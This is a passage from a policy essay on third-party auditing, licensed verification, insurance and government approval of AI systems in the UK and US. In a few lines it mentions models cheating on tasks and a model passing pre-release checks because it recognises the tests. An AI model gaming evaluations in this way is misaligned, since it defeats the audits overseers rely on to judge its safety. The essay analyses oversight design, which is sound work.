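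Britain is still far from having such a profession. In 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by the professional body BCS, for an initial year. Its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a September 2026 meeting, describes all three as under way and notes that the sector still lacks an agreed skills framework and a professional body to uphold standards.

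The government has also put money into measurement. The roadmap announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and NPL, the national measurement laboratory, now leads a Centre for AI Measurement that is meant to deliver the fund's objectives. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT. If that comes out of the fund, little will be left for anyone else. The centre could still be a good use of the money, because better tests would help with failures that making auditors more honest cannot fix.

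### Licensed verifiers and the danger of leniency

Other proposals would license whole firms. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments should decide what results they want from AI companies and require the companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. These firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government supervised them.

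Fathom, an American organisation, campaigns for a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licensed "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in gain a trusted signal and legal clarity.

A standard based on outcomes could correct the failure in the chatbot example, where ISO/IEC 42001 let the company choose its own limit and test only short questions. A government could instead require that fewer than 1 per cent of realistic conversations contain dangerous advice, and let the verifier choose the method. But someone would still have to measure the result, and *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably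 measure what assessors want.

Clients often help decide what a good result is. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says she works with the client to define "good" every time because clear standards don't exist. This can produce a test that suits the product, but it also lets the client ask for an easier one. Government standards would limit the client's ability to do so.

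They would not stop verifiers from competing on leniency. A verifier that loses its licence loses all its future business, but this threat works only if false passes are likely to be discovered. The government would therefore have to repeat some verifications, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. The staff who repeat them would need to be as skilled as the verifiers, so the government couldn't leave all the expertise to the private sector.

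Legal protection would give developers more reason to choose lenient verifiers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which companies certified in an area such as children's safety would receive some protection from liability. If verification costs a developer €1 million and the protection saves it €5 million in expected damages, the developer will want the certificate even if no customer cares about it, and will gain most by choosing the verifier least likely to refuse. South Korea's reduced fines for certified companies create a similar incentive. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

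California has passed a voluntary scheme, Senate Bill 813, but it will be some time before anyone can judge it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to certify verifiers, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have let auditors check a system against either state law or an "advanced safety standard". If the final scheme offers both kinds of audit, buyers will need to know which one a company passed. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

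Other states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot. Fathom welcomed both measures. A voluntary scheme could attract few applicants, as Malta's did, unless large customers or insurers ask for the certificate.

As introduced in July 2026, the federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each of them would have to retain a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether its safety framework and precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that a separate auditor would certify that the developer was following its framework.

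This division of labour matches the two kinds of decoupling well. The auditor would look for developers that ignore a good framework, and the verifier would look for developers that follow a framework too weak to prevent harm. Few of the older schemes gave anyone the verifier's task.

But each developer would still hire its own verifier, so it could favour a lenient one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also argues that the bill lacks truly independent verification and does not require companies to record events as they happen. The breast implant case supports the point about records, because purchase records could have exposed the fraud.

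### Insurers as buyers of audits

An insurer that covers a chatbot's mistakes loses money if it trusts a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider insurers natural buyers of audits, because insurers want an accurate estimate of the risk, while developers mostly want to pass the audit.

Suppose a serious failure would cost an insurer €1 million, and the chance of one in a year is 5 per cent at a weak company and 1 per cent at a sound one. If half the companies are weak and the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each about €30,000 a year, ignoring its own costs. An audit that reliably identified the sound companies would let it charge them €10,000. The €20,000 saving would barely cover the cheap audits in the earlier examples and would be far less than the price of a level 1 audit. If a failure cost €20 million, the saving would be €400,000, and a much more thorough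 audit would make sense.

Insurance would therefore support serious audits mainly where policies are large. Even then, the insurer cares only about losses it has to pay. If a policy pays out at most €5 million, the insurer has no financial reason to find out whether a disaster would cost €50 million or €5 billion. It also loses nothing from harm for which nobody can successfully sue. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with everyday failures in the use of AI, and least with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

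Insurance policies provide little evidence. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their general policies, and others have started to sell special cover for it. techUK says insurers are taking assurance into account in coverage decisions, but gives no figures for prices or claims. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well any alternative to client payment works.

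The best comparison is between the cyber insurance claims of companies with and without Cyber Essentials, though the gap may partly reflect other differences between the companies. AI insurers could produce better evidence by offering free audits to a random half of their customers and comparing claims. If the audited half had fewer serious failures, the audits would have prevented some. If it had as many, the insurer might still use audits to set prices, but couldn't promote them as a way to make AI safer.

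### Pooled fees, public evaluators and uncommissioned tests

A common fund would more completely separate paying for audits from choosing the auditors. Developers would pay a levy, and an independent body would choose the auditors. If the industry had yearly sales of €50 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise €50 million, enough for 25 audits at €2 million each. The fund could also pay for computing, so auditors would not need free credits from the company they were auditing.

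The Gujarat experiment supports this proposal more directly than any of the others, but it also assigned auditors at random and back-checked their work. Random assignment would be difficult at the frontier because there are so few auditors. If only four firms could do an audit and two had recently advised the developer, the draw would be between the remaining two, and the developer could try to please both in advance. A levy would also need a law or an industry-wide agreement, since a developer could otherwise avoid both the fee and the audit by staying out.

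Governments can also employ evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and they put METR's staff at between 21 and 50. The institute doesn't need fees from developers, and it publishes more about its methods and findings than other public evaluators do.

A publicly funded evaluator still depends on developers for access. Developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of say over the terms, so the evaluator may worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. A legal right to test would remove that worry. The institute also concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, so the hospital could not expect it to check whether a chatbot explained medicines safely.

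Outsiders can run some tests without an invitation from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI already rely on public information and products that anyone can use. A tester can buy access to several developers' models, give them the same tasks and publish the results. Such a comparison would show any large difference in how often two models from the same developer cheated, which a company-wide certificate could hide.

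Uncommissioned tests avoid two failures common in the older schemes. The tester decides which products to examine, so weak developers can't avoid scrutiny by declining to apply. Developers also can't keep bad results private, as some of New York's employers appear to have done. But an outside tester usually has only a customer's access, and can't check what happened during training or whether managers ignored a warning. Developers can learn to do well on a public test, and a commercial tester may hope to sell its services to the companies it ranks.

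Terms of service meant to prevent misuse can also discourage honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" for researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Developers could promise this protection without waiting for a law. It would cost them little compared with a full audit, and would make uncommissioned testing a better check on commissioned testing.

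### Government approval before release

*Check Before Launch*, by the American think tank Third Way, proposes a public alternative to licensed verifiers. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would screen models, letting safer ones through and stopping those with unacceptable risks.

The bills with licensed verifiers would rely on prosecutors and courts instead. In June 2026 the FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license verifiers. According to Fathom, a verifier that found noncompliance or an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states. Depending on the breach, the attorneys general could ask a court for penalties or for an order against the developer. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reporting sets penalties of up to $1 million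 per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it in July 2026.

Compulsory approval would correct the failures of voluntary membership. A developer could not stay out, move to an easier certifier or keep selling after a refusal. The power to block a model would also give an evaluator's report force, as the threat of losing electricity did in Gujarat.

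Approval before release would do less to catch problems that appear afterwards. A model could pass because it recognised the tests, or develop a fault in a later update. Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. These auditors would be more likely to notice either problem, provided they could see records from ordinary use. But they might grow too close to the company's staff, so it would make sense to rotate them, as with factory auditors.

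A public evaluator also has reasons to be lenient. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want to block a popular model. If it approves a model that later causes harm, withdrawing the approval means admitting a mistake. South Korea's agency is in this position with Coupang. CAISI has far fewer resources than its British counterpart, according to Brundage and colleagues, and would need many more staff before its approval meant much. Publishing the test results and letting outside researchers repeat the tests would make it harder for an agency to ignore a bad result.

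### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

The most obvious objection to stricter audits is the expense. A company with annual sales of $2 million would have to spend at least 15 per cent of that on a level 1 audit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up on a product instead. Lawmakers can limit this burden by exempting small companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Great American AI Act draft applied to frontier developers with revenues of more than $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

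A revenue threshold is simple, but it can exempt a laboratory that has a dangerous model and earns little because it sells no products. Brundage and colleagues prefer to think in terms of capability, though they admit that measures such as revenue or computing power are easier to administer. Regulators could combine the two by exempting small companies unless their models score highly on tests for dangerous abilities.

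Developers also object that auditors could leak trade secrets or let someone steal a model. This is a serious risk, but other industries manage similar ones. Companies considering a merger let a small team read confidential files in a closed environment, and an AI auditor could work on the developer's premises in the same way. METR read the full version of an Anthropic safety document and then commented publicly on whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable, which gave readers an outside opinion on cuts they could not check themselves.

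Technical methods could eventually reveal even less confidential information. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use. For now, strict access rules are better than waiting for the technology.

The shortage of experts is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If there are 300, and a level 2 audit takes ten of them half a year, they could do 60 audits a year. That might be enough for the leading developers, but not for the thousands of companies that build products on their models. Academics and security testers could add to the numbers. If a rule suddenly required thousands of audits, many would probably be poor, so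 it would be safer to begin with the most dangerous systems.

The methods are also incomplete. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's audits and other central requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". This is a good argument against making a law depend on a test nobody has developed. It is less persuasive against audits of a company's promises, because an auditor can already check whether the company ran the tests it advertised and kept the results.

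Stricter rules could also drive out small auditors, who may be the most specialised. They have less money for accreditation, and one lawsuit could ruin them. The Partnership on AI would require professional indemnity insurance only if the market is mature enough to offer it. Brundage and colleagues favour some legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave injured people with nobody to sue. Small specialists could also work as subcontractors to a larger firm that takes responsibility for the whole audit. That would keep their skills in the market, but the larger firm would choose its subcontractors and might prefer those who caused its clients the least trouble.
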